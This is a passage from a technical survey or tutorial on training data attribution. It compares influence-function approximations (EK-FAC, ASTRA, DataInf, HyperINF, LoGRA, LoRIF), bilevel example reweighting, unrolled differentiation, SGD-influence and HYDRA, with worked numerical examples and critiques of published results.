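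The part the approximation leaves out is small if the model fits every training example well, because each example's contribution to that part is proportional to the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's outputs. This gradient is large for a mislabelled example the model hasn't memorised, so the approximation may be less accurate on noisy data, where developers most want to use it. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Better Hessians Matter* that the omitted part can matter for influence functions even if people who use the matrix to speed up training can ignore it.

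The Gauss–Newton matrix is still p × p. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) shrinks it in three steps:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer to invert.
2. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient arriving from the layer's output. EK-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, so it can replace the block with two small matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients. This step alone is K-FAC.
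3. It then measures how much the gradients really vary along each of the resulting directions, and uses these values in place of K-FAC's eigenvalues.

EK-FAC needs far less memory than a layer's full block. A layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, can have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which makes 2.4 million weights. Its full block would take 22 terabytes, while the two small matrices take 40 megabytes and the corrected eigenvalues another 9. But EK-FAC can't represent curvature that links layers, and within a layer its directions still come from the independence assumption. Convolutional layers need further assumptions. Unlike an iterative solver, EK-FAC also doesn't get more accurate if it runs for longer.

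Hong and colleagues tested these steps on small networks that classify 8 × 8 images of digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from correcting the eigenvalues in GPT-2-type models, but they compressed the gradients first and judged scores by whether the top-ranked texts contained the relevant grammar or fact, so the two results don't directly conflict. Hong and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to predicting the effect of removing training examples, though its networks were tiny.

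Wang and colleagues combine EK-FAC with the Neumann recursion in ASTRA. At each step, the recursion computes how far the current s is from satisfying the damped equations. ASTRA multiplies this error by EK-FAC's approximate inverse before applying the correction, so low-curvature directions converge almost as fast as the others. One full-sized step from zero gives EK-FAC's estimate, and further steps remove the bias from EK-FAC's assumptions. ASTRA stores what EK-FAC stores, but it also has to compute Hessian-vector products.

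ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps, and Wang and colleagues used α = 0.01 in every setting where they compared it with the plain recursion. Their models ranged from small networks for tabular data to GPT-2, and they retrained on random halves of the data to measure the LDS. ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging the scores from several separately trained models. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the averaged LDS was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. Since the two methods used the same damping, the improvement most likely comes from solving the equations more accurately. Some of the poor results reported for influence functions may therefore be due to inaccurate solvers.

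### DataInf and HyperINF

Two methods that need less computation suit models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Both start from the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples, where gᵢ is the gradient for example i. This average approximates the Hessian when the labels follow the model's own predicted probabilities, a condition that flipped labels violate.

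DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inverting. It replaces the inverse of the average matrix with the average of n inverses, each of which has a closed form:

(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · [I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ)]

Multiplying this by v takes only dot products between gradients, with no iteration and no matrix to store. The swap can give a badly wrong result when the gradients differ. With one parameter, two gradients of 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the average squared gradient is 5, so the correct inverse is 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17. DataInf averages 1/(1 + 1) and 1/(9 + 1) and gets 0.30. According to *HyperINF*, DataInf's error can grow with the square of the number of parameters, which is a reason to limit it to small sets of trainable parameters.

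DataInf also needs the training gradients repeatedly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies it to reward models, which predict which of two answers people prefer. Each gradient is as large as the model, so the paper compresses the gradients while approximately preserving their dot products. After one pass to compute the gradients, scoring takes seconds.

HyperINF computes an actual inverse. To invert a matrix A, it uses Schulz's iteration:

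Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ (2I − AXₜ)

With a suitable starting point, the relative error squares at every step. For example, when computing 1/4 from a starting guess of 0.1, the iteration gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. But each step multiplies full matrices, so A has to be small. For a LoRA matrix with d rows and r columns, HyperINF assumes that the columns of the gradient are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution. One d × d matrix can then replace the rd × rd one, which reduces the memory needed to 0.4% when r = 16. This approximation ignores correlations between columns and differences in their distributions.

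*HyperINF* flipped 20% of the labels in six language tasks and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text classifier. The 20% of examples with the most harmful scores included 58% of the flipped labels on average with HyperINF, 52% with DataInf and 36% with LiSSA. DataInf did better than HyperINF on one of the six tasks. Using the full matrix gave HyperINF no clear advantage, so its assumption about columns seems to do little harm here. But finding flipped labels is a different task from predicting changes in validation loss.

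### Projected and low-rank gradients

Projection methods shrink the gradients before computing the curvature matrix. Multiplying long vectors by a suitable random matrix makes them much shorter while approximately preserving their dot products. LoGRA and TrackStar do this separately for the two sides of each layer's gradient matrix. Reducing each side eightfold turns a 768 × 3,072 gradient in GPT-2 small into a 96 × 384 one, with about 37,000 numbers. The curvature matrix for that layer then takes around 5 GB, which is small enough to invert directly.

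Both methods store the projected gradient of every training example, ignore curvature between layers and lose some detail in the projection. TrackStar also uses the validation gradients to estimate curvature. Like Sindlinger and colleagues' method, it normalises the gradients, which has the same drawback here. Less aggressive projection improves accuracy, but the curvature matrix grows quickly. With a fourfold reduction per side, it would take 87 GB for that one layer.

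LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) makes milder projection practical by adding two more compression steps. It approximates each projected gradient matrix by a few pairs of vectors, or even a single pair, and it keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients vary most. Along a kept direction with curvature c, the inverse is 1/(c + λ). Along all the others, LoRIF treats the curvature as zero and uses 1/λ, so the low-curvature directions that Wang and colleagues found important still count. This approximation does little harm if their curvature is far below λ.

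Li, Le and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 small with 232,585 training sequences. They scored the training data against each of 487 validation sequences separately, and retrained on random halves of the data to compute the LDS. The table uses GiB, and one GiB is about 1.07 GB.

| Method | Reduction per side | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Preparation | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | none | 0.39 | 2.1 | 7 hours | 20 hours |
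| TrackStar | 8× | 0.26 | 575 | not given | 241 s |
| LoGRA | 8× | 0.31 | 575 | 37 min | 211 s |
| LoGRA | 16× | 0.21 | 144 | 19 min | 56 s |
| LoRIF, 32 pairs | 4× | 0.34 | 511 | 6 hours | 287 s |
| LoRIF, 1 pair | 4× | 0.21 | 17 | 48 min | 26 s |

EK-FAC was the most accurate and by far the slowest, because it recomputed the training gradients. LoRIF with one pair matched the accuracy of the smaller version of LoGRA while using about a ninth of the storage. When Li, Le and colleagues stored the projected gradients in full, LoRIF's LDS rose to 0.39 but the storage rose to 2,298 GiB, so compressing the gradients seems to account for most of the accuracy gap between LoRIF and EK-FAC. Including the Hessian mattered more than any of these choices, since LoGRA's projection without it gave an LDS of 0.06.

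They also applied LoRIF to fine-tuning data for two much larger models, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. Repeated retraining was infeasible at that size, so they took one more training step on the highest-ranked helpful examples and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. On Apertus-70B, it rose by 0.39% with LoRIF and 0.18% with LoGRA. LoRIF used 1,335 GiB and LoGRA used 1,815 GiB. This is good evidence that LoRIF runs at scale and finds relevant examples, but the experiment didn't test whether the examples ranked as harmful are actually harmful.

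### The separate cost of training gradients

Even with an exact s, we must still compute its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Wang and colleagues point out that this takes a backward pass through the model for the entire training set. For large models, this can take far longer than the curvature calculation. Li, Le and colleagues spent 68 hours preparing LoGRA for OLMo-3-7B, of which the inverse curvature matrices took less than 14 minutes. For Apertus-70B, computing the gradients took 180 hours on two H200 processors, even though they had cut each example to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

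Storing the gradients avoids repeating this pass, but uncompressed gradients for the GPT-2 small experiment would take up about 115 terabytes. Whether storage is worthwhile depends on how often the developer will use the stored gradients. For OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's more accurate setting took four hours longer to prepare than LoGRA, and it would recover that time after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries.

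A developer with one validation set may not need to store gradients. After fitting the curvature and computing s from the average validation gradient, they can go through the training set once more, keeping one score per example and discarding each gradient. EK-FAC's 20 hours in the table were for 487 separate validation sequences, so scoring against their average would probably take much less time.

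## Example weights as hyperparameters

Example weights count as hyperparameters because ordinary training keeps every weight fixed at 1/n. A developer could instead choose the weights that give the lowest validation loss. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one optimisation contains another.

### The two-level problem

Write w = (w₁, …, wₙ) for the example weights. The inner level trains the model with those weights:

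θ*(w) = the parameters θ that minimise w₁ · L(z₁, θ) + … + wₙ · L(zₙ, θ)

The outer level minimises V(θ*(w)), the validation loss of the trained model, over the example weights w. Deleting an example means setting its weight to 0, which is why the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as a hard version of reweighting. A set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try them all. Instead, the hypergradient, the vector of derivatives of V(θ*(w)) with respect to the n weights, gives a direction in which to change the weights.

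*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) splits a hypergradient into a direct effect on the validation loss and an indirect effect through the trained parameters θ*(w). Example weights appear only in the training loss, so their direct effect is zero. By the chain rule, the indirect effect is the validation gradient times the derivative of θ*(w) with respect to wᵢ.

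That rate comes from the same argument as the influence score. Differentiating the condition that the weighted gradients add up to zero gives:

H_w · ∂θ*/∂wᵢ + ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) = 0

H_w is the Hessian of the weighted training loss. As *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) points out, the other term is simply the example's own gradient, because wᵢ multiplies only that example's loss. Solving for the rate and multiplying by the validation gradient gives the hypergradient:

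**∂V/∂wᵢ = −∇V(θ*)ᵀ H_w⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*)**

When every weight is 1/n, H_w is the ordinary Hessian H and θ* is the trained optimum θ̂. The right-hand side is then the influence score of zᵢ, because raising wᵢ above 1/n is the same as giving the example extra weight ε. *BLADE* (2026), which presents a data selection method for language models, describes influence functions as a snapshot of the hypergradient at uniform weights. *Data Summarization via Bilevel Optimization* (2021) proves that, for a small training set built one example at a time, its bilevel rule and the influence function give the same next example.

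If the training loss has no separate penalty on the parameters, multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't move the minimum, so the influence scores at equal weights add up to zero. In the four-value example they were −4.5, −3, −1.5 and +9. The scores therefore only compare training examples with one another. Even a dataset in which every label is wrong will have some examples that count as helpful, unless all its scores are zero.

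### Implicit differentiation and what replaced it

Computing a hypergradient from the condition that training has reached an optimum is called implicit differentiation. Lorraine and colleagues turned it into a procedure for tuning hyperparameters during training. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the parameters for a while with the current hyperparameters.
2. Compute the validation gradient v and approximate s = H⁻¹v.
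3. Multiply s by the matrix that describes how each hyperparameter changes the training gradient. For example weights, this amounts to computing −s · ∇L(zᵢ, θ) for each example.
4. Move the hyperparameters a small step against the resulting hypergradient.

For the inverse, they used the Neumann series from the previous section and stopped after K terms:

H⁻¹ ≈ α · [I + (I − αH) + … + (I − αH)ᴷ⁻¹]

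The paper's printed formula omits the leading α, which changes the length of the hypergradient but not its direction. The developer needs to keep only a few parameter-sized vectors in memory at once, however many terms they use.

In one experiment, Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by a second network, whose 6,659 parameters were the hyperparameters. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity matrix in place of H⁻¹, and 94.6% with three terms of the series. Three terms are far too few to capture directions with low curvature, as the two-parameter example showed. A rough hypergradient can evidently improve hyperparameters over many small updates, but this doesn't mean it would rank training examples accurately, and none of the paper's experiments weighted training examples.

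These results are now mainly of historical interest. For scoring examples at the end of training, EK-FAC and ASTRA approximate the inverse much better than a few terms of the series. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier gradient-based methods, including this one, never scaled beyond relatively small settings. Its algorithm, REPLAY, differentiates through the training run and works on models with billions of parameters.

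*BLADE* avoids the inverse in a different way. Alongside the ordinary model, it trains a reference model that also learns from the validation set. Suppose the reference model minimises V(θ) + M · R(θ), where M is a large number. Its parameters differ from θ̂ by about −H⁻¹∇V(θ̂)/M. To first order, the loss on a training example is therefore higher under the reference model by the example's influence score divided by M, so a developer can estimate the score by multiplying the difference between the two losses by M. In the four-value example with M = 100, the reference model has θ = 3.985. The loss on the value 10 rises from 18 to 18.089, and 100 times this rise is 8.9, close to the exact score of 9.

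In practice, BLADE's scores are rougher than this because the reference model gets only a limited number of gradient steps before the method uses it, and both models are still in training. BLADE also scores individual tokens within each batch and excludes from the loss those that look least useful at that moment. This suits a developer who wants to train a better language model in one run, but it doesn't produce a list of harmful examples to inspect.

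Even with a better solver, θ*(w) isn't a single point, because a network has many minima. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) chooses one of the minima and differentiates there. Its practical version runs several short training branches to choose the minimum.

### Differentiating through the steps of training

Unrolling computes the hypergradient from the training steps themselves, so it doesn't need an optimum. With learning rate η and extra weight ε on a training example z, step t of gradient descent is:

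θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · [∇R(θₜ) + ε · ∇L(z, θₜ)]

Write δₜ for the sensitivity dθₜ/dε, the rate at which the parameters at step t change with the extra weight. The starting parameters don't depend on the weight, so δ₀ = 0. Differentiating the update at ε = 0 gives a recurrence:

**δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η Hₜ δₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ)**

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss at θₜ. The last term is the example's direct effect on the parameters at this step. The middle term describes how training partly undoes the effects of earlier steps, faster in directions with high curvature. After T steps, the influence score is ∇V(θ_T)ᵀδ_T. With batches of B examples, Hₜ is the Hessian of the current batch's loss, and the last term is multiplied by n/B if the batch contains z and is zero otherwise.

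At an optimum, the recurrence turns into the Neumann series. Suppose training continues for K steps from θ̂, with the extra weight applied from then on. The parameters stay at θ̂ when ε = 0, so the Hessian H and the example's gradient g are the same at every step. Applying the recurrence K times gives:

δ_K = −η · [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] g

This is the K-term approximation to −H⁻¹g, with the learning rate η in place of α. The series sums to −[I − (I − ηH)ᴷ]H⁻¹g, a form that appears in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

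With H = 1 and η = 0.5, the fraction of the full answer after K steps is 1 − 0.5ᴷ, which is 50%, 75% and 87.5% after one, two and three steps. For the 10 in the four-value example, g is −6, so the sensitivity after those steps is 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. Multiplying by the validation gradient of 1.5 gives scores of 4.5, 6.75 and 7.875, approaching 9.

Along a direction with curvature 0.01, 100 steps at the same learning rate recover only 39% of the full answer. For a solver this is an error, but if training itself lasted only 100 steps, the smaller answer is correct, because training wouldn't have moved further in that direction. Stopping training early therefore acts like damping, just as stopping the solver early does. Bae and colleagues put the equivalent damping at 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps, which gives developers a principled starting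 point for choosing the damping.

Real training also moves the parameters, so the gradients in the recurrence change. Suppose training on the four values starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.5 and stops after three steps at θ = 3.5. The sensitivity for the 10 is 6.75 and the validation gradient is 1, so the exact score for this run is 6.75. The influence formula evaluated at θ = 3.5 gives 6.5, while the score at the true optimum is 9. Some papers, such as *MAGIC* (2025), use "exact influence function" for the derivative through the actual run, so the term can refer to different numbers.

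Unrolling can also account for the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and when each example appeared in training. This matters if a model trains on one dataset and then on another. Bae and colleagues note that the model may have partly forgotten the first dataset, whereas the usual influence formula treats the final parameters as optimal for both datasets together. However, an unrolled score describes only one run, and a run with different random choices may give a different score.

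### Forward and reverse accumulation

There are two ways to carry out the recurrence. Forward accumulation computes δₜ alongside training. It needs one parameter-sized vector for each training example it tracks, but not the parameters from earlier steps. At the end, the developer can multiply each vector by any number of validation gradients.

Reverse accumulation starts from the validation gradient and goes backwards through the run. Each step after t multiplies the effect that an example had on the parameters at step t by a matrix I − ηH. These matrices are the same for every training example, so the procedure can apply them to the validation gradient once and use the result for all examples. It keeps a single vector u, initially ∇V(θ_T). At each step t, it adds −η · uᵀ∇L(z, θₜ) to the score of each example used in that step, with the same n/B factor for batches, and then replaces u with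 u − ηHₜu.

One backward pass therefore scores every training example against one validation target, such as the average validation loss. But it needs the parameters from every step in reverse order. The simplest solution is to store them all.

The table compares the methods for a model with p parameters, n training examples and T training steps. It treats the batch size as a constant and leaves out the original training run.

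| Method | Time | Memory | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one example | O(Tp) | O(p) | one example, any number of validation targets |
| Forward, every example | O(Tnp) | O(np) | all examples, any number of validation targets |
| Reverse, storing every step | O(Tp) | O(Tp) | all examples, one validation target |
| Implicit, K solver steps | O((K + n)p) | O(p) | all examples, one validation target |

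Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) derived forward and reverse accumulation for general hyperparameters in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, and timed both on a network with 199,210 parameters. The time for forward accumulation grew in proportion to the number of example weights they added as hyperparameters, while the time for reverse accumulation hardly changed.

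For GPT-2 small, one parameter-sized vector takes about half a gigabyte. Tracking the 232,585 training sequences from the earlier experiment by forward accumulation would take about 115 terabytes. Reverse accumulation over a run of 10,000 steps would need about 5 terabytes for the stored parameters. Maclaurin and colleagues avoided most of this storage by running gradient descent with momentum backwards, keeping only the information that each step would otherwise lose. With a momentum of 0.9, this cut memory use by a factor of 200. REPLAY instead stores a few steps and recomputes the others. In *HYDRA*, Chen and colleagues made forward accumulation much faster by dropping the Hessian term.

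A single forward run can also track the effect of downweighting a whole group of examples together, such as everything from one supplier, using one vector. Similarly, a single reverse run can use the average gradient of a validation set of any size. Computing separate scores for each of ten classes takes ten reverse runs, and computing them for each of 500 test images takes 500.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to estimate the scores for 500 CIFAR-10 test images from 50 reverse runs, each on a well-chosen combination of the images, plus 50 forward runs. They tested the scores by retraining the network without random sets of 1% of the training data. The LDS was 0.91 with all 500 reverse runs but only 0.34 with 50, even with their best method for using fewer runs. Scoring against one average validation loss avoids this problem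 but introduces the cancellations described earlier.

### SGD-influence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, were the first to use unrolling to score individual training examples. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches. They imagined repeating a training run with the same starting parameters and batches, but leaving out one example's gradient whenever that example appeared in a batch. They called the resulting change in the parameters the example's SGD-influence.

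Computing this exactly would take one run per example, so they estimated it by the recurrence. For a training example z, multiplying the estimate by the validation gradient gives the predicted removal effect:

**Σₜ (ηₜ/B) · ∇V(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₜ)**

The sum covers every step t whose batch contained z. A negative result means z is harmful. The method saves the parameters, learning rate and batch members at each step, then computes the effects for all examples by reverse accumulation.

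Hara and colleagues tested the estimates on three small tasks, using census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. Each task had only 200 training and 200 validation examples, so they could carry out all 200 altered runs. They measured how well the estimates agreed with those runs by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For logistic regression, the average tau was 0.93 to 0.95 with SGD-influence and 0.70 to 0.85 with Koh and Liang's method. For a small neural network, it was 0.45 to 0.75 with SGD-influence and 0.27 to 0.54 with Koh and Liang's method.

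This comparison somewhat favours SGD-influence. The altered runs kept the original batches and stopping point, which SGD-influence takes into account and the other method does not. The test also measured the validation gradient times the true parameter change, so it left out any error from treating the validation loss as linear. The lower figures for the network still show that the recurrence itself becomes less accurate when the Hessian changes as the parameters move. For such models, the paper's bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little for a long run.

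Storage was the other difficulty. In a larger experiment, Hara and colleagues trained on 50,000 images for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 64, which meant saving about 15,600 sets of parameters. They also tried going back through only the last epoch, which needs about 780 sets but ignores an example's effect during earlier epochs. According to Bae and colleagues, no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than about 300,000 parameters by 2024.

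Most developers now train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to scale each parameter's step. The SGD formula leaves out this scaling. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version that also tracks how the running averages respond to an example. They measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step, and computed the rank correlation with each method's predictions:

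| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but high learning rates still made the predictions much worse. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation at each step. This approximation is less accurate when steps are large, and its errors build up over the rest of the run. An unrolled score is therefore unreliable for an example that appeared early in a long run at a high learning rate.

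### Scoring once or optimising the weights

Influence functions and SGD-influence score the examples once, at their normal weights. A developer can also follow the hypergradient: change the weights slightly, train again, compute a new hypergradient and repeat. The difference matters because the scores change as the weights do. This table shows what happens in the four-value example when only the weight of the 10 changes:

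| Weight of the 10, relative to normal | Trained θ | Validation loss | Influence score of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.25 | +9.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 0.33 | +5.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | −5.3 |

The score at normal weight correctly indicates that reducing the weight on the 10 would lower the validation loss. It can't show that the best weight is a fifth of the normal one, or that restoring a little weight would help once the 10 is removed. Repeated small updates to the weight would stop near 0.2, where the hypergradient is zero.

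Franceschi and colleagues used this approach in an experiment called data hyper-cleaning. They took 5,000 MNIST training images and corrupted the labels of half of them. They used another 5,000 images with clean labels for validation and 10,000 more for testing. Each training image had an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is the normal weight, and the sum of the weights could not exceed a fixed limit. For each update, they trained a simple linear classifier, computed the hypergradient by reverse accumulation, adjusted the weights and brought them back within the limits. Finally, they discarded the images with zero weight and trained on the rest together with the validation images.

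With a limit of 1,000 on the total weight, the final classifier got 90.07% of the test images right. Training on everything, including the corrupted labels, gave 87.74%, and removing exactly the corrupted images gave 90.46%. Limits of 1,500 to 2,500 produced almost the same accuracy. Test accuracy kept improving even after the procedure began to discard some correctly labelled images.

These results show that following the hypergradient can find wrong labels, but the conditions were unusually good. The validation set was clean, as large as the training set, and had twice as many correct labels as the training set. Franceschi and colleagues didn't report the accuracy from training on the validation images alone, so it isn't clear how much the recovered training images, about 2,500 of them, added. They also didn't compare their procedure with scoring the images once and deleting the worst.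 Their procedure takes far more computation, since every update to the example weights needs another training run and another backward pass.

Hyper-cleaning on MNIST remains a benchmark for bilevel methods, and *Select-then-differentiate* includes it. For language models, recent work often reduces the number of weights by giving one to each source or group of data. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) does this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of preferred and rejected answers, where good weights should favour the preferred group. *Data Optimization for LLMs* cites a bilevel group-weighting method that scales to models with over 20 billion parameters. A few group weights are much easier to optimise than millions of example weights, but they can't be used to identify a harmful example within an otherwise useful group.

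## Following training without the Hessian

Forward accumulation needs a Hessian-vector product for every tracked example at every training step. HYDRA (Chen et al., 2021) avoids this by dropping the Hessian term, which leaves little more than a running sum of the example's gradients. Two other common scores, TracIn and the plain gradient dot product, also omit curvature. All three are simple to compute, but omitting curvature can give a score the wrong sign.

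### HYDRA step by step

HYDRA follows gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. With momentum, each step moves along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters, equal to ½λ times the squared length of θ. If mₜ is the decaying sum and β is the fraction of it that carries over to the next step, training makes these updates:

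mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (gradient of the batch loss at θₜ₋₁) + λθₜ₋₁

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ mₜ

Extra weight ε on a training example z changes both mₜ and θₜ, so there are two sensitivities to track. Write cₜ for dmₜ/dε and, as before, δₜ for dθₜ/dε. Differentiating the updates gives:

**cₜ = β cₜ₋₁ + Hₜ₋₁ δₜ₋₁ + λ δₜ₋₁ + (n/B) ∇L(z, θₜ₋₁)**

**δₜ = δₜ₋₁ − ηₜ cₜ**

The term with n/B appears only when the batch contains z. H is the Hessian of the batch loss without the penalty. The penalty and damping both add curvature λ in every direction, so they share a symbol.

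The factor n/B corrects for how rarely an example appears. With 50,000 examples and batches of 64, each example is in about one batch out of 781, so its extra weight has to be multiplied by 781 in that batch to have the right effect over a whole pass through the data.

The fast version of HYDRA deletes Hₜ₋₁δₜ₋₁ and keeps everything else:

1. Before training, set δ and c to zero.
2. At each training step, multiply c by β and add λδ.
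3. If the batch contains z, add n/B times the gradient of z's loss to c.
4. Subtract ηₜc from δ.
5. After the last step, take the dot product of δ with the validation gradient ∇V(θ_T). This is the estimated influence score.

Chen and colleagues call the predicted effect of removing an example its contribution, which equals minus this score divided by n. On MNIST, the contributions had a standard deviation of about 0.000001, but one training image, a 5 that looks like a 6, had a contribution of −0.0001. Deleting it should lower the average loss on the 10,000 test images by 0.0001, or their total loss by 1. About 0.31 of that predicted drop came from a single test image, a 6 that the network mistook for a 5, so one image can account for much of an extreme score even when the test set has 10,000.

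### What the missing term does

Without the Hessian term, each parameter change from an example's gradient lasts for the rest of the run, except that weight decay shrinks it slightly.

In the four-value example, training started from the optimum with a learning rate of 0.5. The exact sensitivity for the value 10 went from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6. HYDRA instead adds 3 at every step, giving 3, 6, 9 and so on. Only weight decay limits this growth, and the limit is 6/λ, or 300,000 for λ = 0.00002.

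In a model with one parameter, this inflates every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. With more parameters, it gives too much weight to directions with high curvature, where training would have undone most of the push. In the earlier two-parameter example, the harmful training example had an influence score of +1. After 200 steps at the optimum with a learning rate of 0.5, the exact recurrence gives +0.27, and it approaches +1 with more steps. HYDRA gives −98, which makes the example look strongly helpful.

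HYDRA usually does better than this in real training runs. An example's gradient shrinks as the network learns to fit it, and most schedules lower the learning rate over time, so later steps add less. HYDRA should work best when a run is short or when most of an example's influence comes from directions with low curvature. Neither condition is easy to check without computing the curvature.

### The error bounds

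Chen and colleagues give two theorems about the error from dropping the Hessian, both for gradient descent without momentum. Theorem 1 says that the error in δₜ is less than:

L · M · η₁ / (ηₜλ)

Here L is an upper limit on the curvature, and M is an upper limit on the length of the exact sensitivity. If the learning rate is constant, the bound is LM/λ. The experiments used λ = 0.00002 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so with L = 1 the bound allows an error 50,000 times as large as M. Setting every sensitivity to zero would give an error of at most M. The bound also weakens as the learning rate falls, and cutting the rate tenfold raises the bound to 500,000 times M.

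This bound can't be made much tighter in general, because the value 10 comes arbitrarily close to it. For that value, the exact sensitivity approaches 6 and HYDRA's approaches 300,000, which is LM/λ for L = 1 and M = 6.

A short run has a tighter limit. Each step adds at most ηₜLM to the error, so the total can't exceed LM times the sum of the learning rates. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, cut to 0.001 at epoch 5. The learning rates add up to about 51, so without momentum the error would be at most about 51LM. That is far below 500,000LM, but still too large to be useful unless the curvature is very low.

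The claim in Theorem 2 that the error tends to zero if the learning rate decays exponentially is false. The proof relies on (1 − ηₜλ)ᵗ tending to 0, but an exponentially decaying ηₜ shrinks much faster than t grows, so the expression tends to 1. A related theorem in the supplement depends on the same step.

A small counterexample satisfies all the theorem's conditions. Take two training values, +1 and −1, with loss ½(θ − x)² on a value x, and start training at θ = 0. The two gradients cancel, so θ never moves. Let the learning rate start at 0.5 and halve at every step, with λ = 0.01. The sensitivities to extra weight on the value +1 are:

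| Step | Learning rate | Exact sensitivity | Sensitivity without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The error settles at about 0.29. As the learning rate decays, the later steps become too small to change either sensitivity, so the error from earlier steps remains.

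### Tests against the exact recurrence

Since the theorems offer little assurance, the case for HYDRA depends on experiments. Chen and colleagues trained LeNet-5, the smaller of their two networks, on Fashion-MNIST for 200 epochs. They tracked 500 training images with and without the Hessian term, and also scored them with Koh and Liang's influence functions, using the LiSSA recursion to approximate the inverse. They then compared both estimates with the Hessian-aware hypergradient:

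| | HYDRA | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.986 | 0.820 |
| Scores with the wrong sign | 1.4% | 13.0% |

On these 500 images, HYDRA got about 7 signs wrong and influence functions got about 65 wrong. So omitting the Hessian did little harm to the ranking in this run, even though the theory allows very large errors.

But this test measured accuracy against the Hessian-aware hypergradient, which Chen and colleagues didn't check by removing any of the 500 images and retraining. Even the exact hypergradient is a linear approximation, and Hara and colleagues found that it can be quite inaccurate for a neural network. The test also favours HYDRA, because HYDRA and the Hessian-aware hypergradient follow the same training run, while influence functions estimate where training would settle. Some of the gap may also come from LiSSA, which is inaccurate when poorly tuned.

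Chen and colleagues also measured the average length of the error in δ. It levelled off at 0.74 after about 70 epochs, which they take as support for their bound. They don't give the length of the exact sensitivities, so it isn't clear whether 0.74 is large or small. The levelling off may simply reflect the learning-rate schedule, which halved the rate whenever the loss stopped improving. Once the rate is close to zero, neither sensitivity can change much, as in the counterexample.

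On DenseNet-40, the larger network, tracking 20,000 examples for one epoch took about 49 hours with Hessian-vector products and about 3 minutes without them. However, forward accumulation is a slow way to do the exact calculation for so many examples. With the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, an epoch has 625 steps, so exact forward accumulation needs up to 12.5 million Hessian-vector products. Reverse accumulation from one average validation loss would need only 625, plus about 440 MB to store the parameters from every step. The 49-hour comparison therefore matters mainly to someone scoring the same examples against many validation targets.

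### Memory

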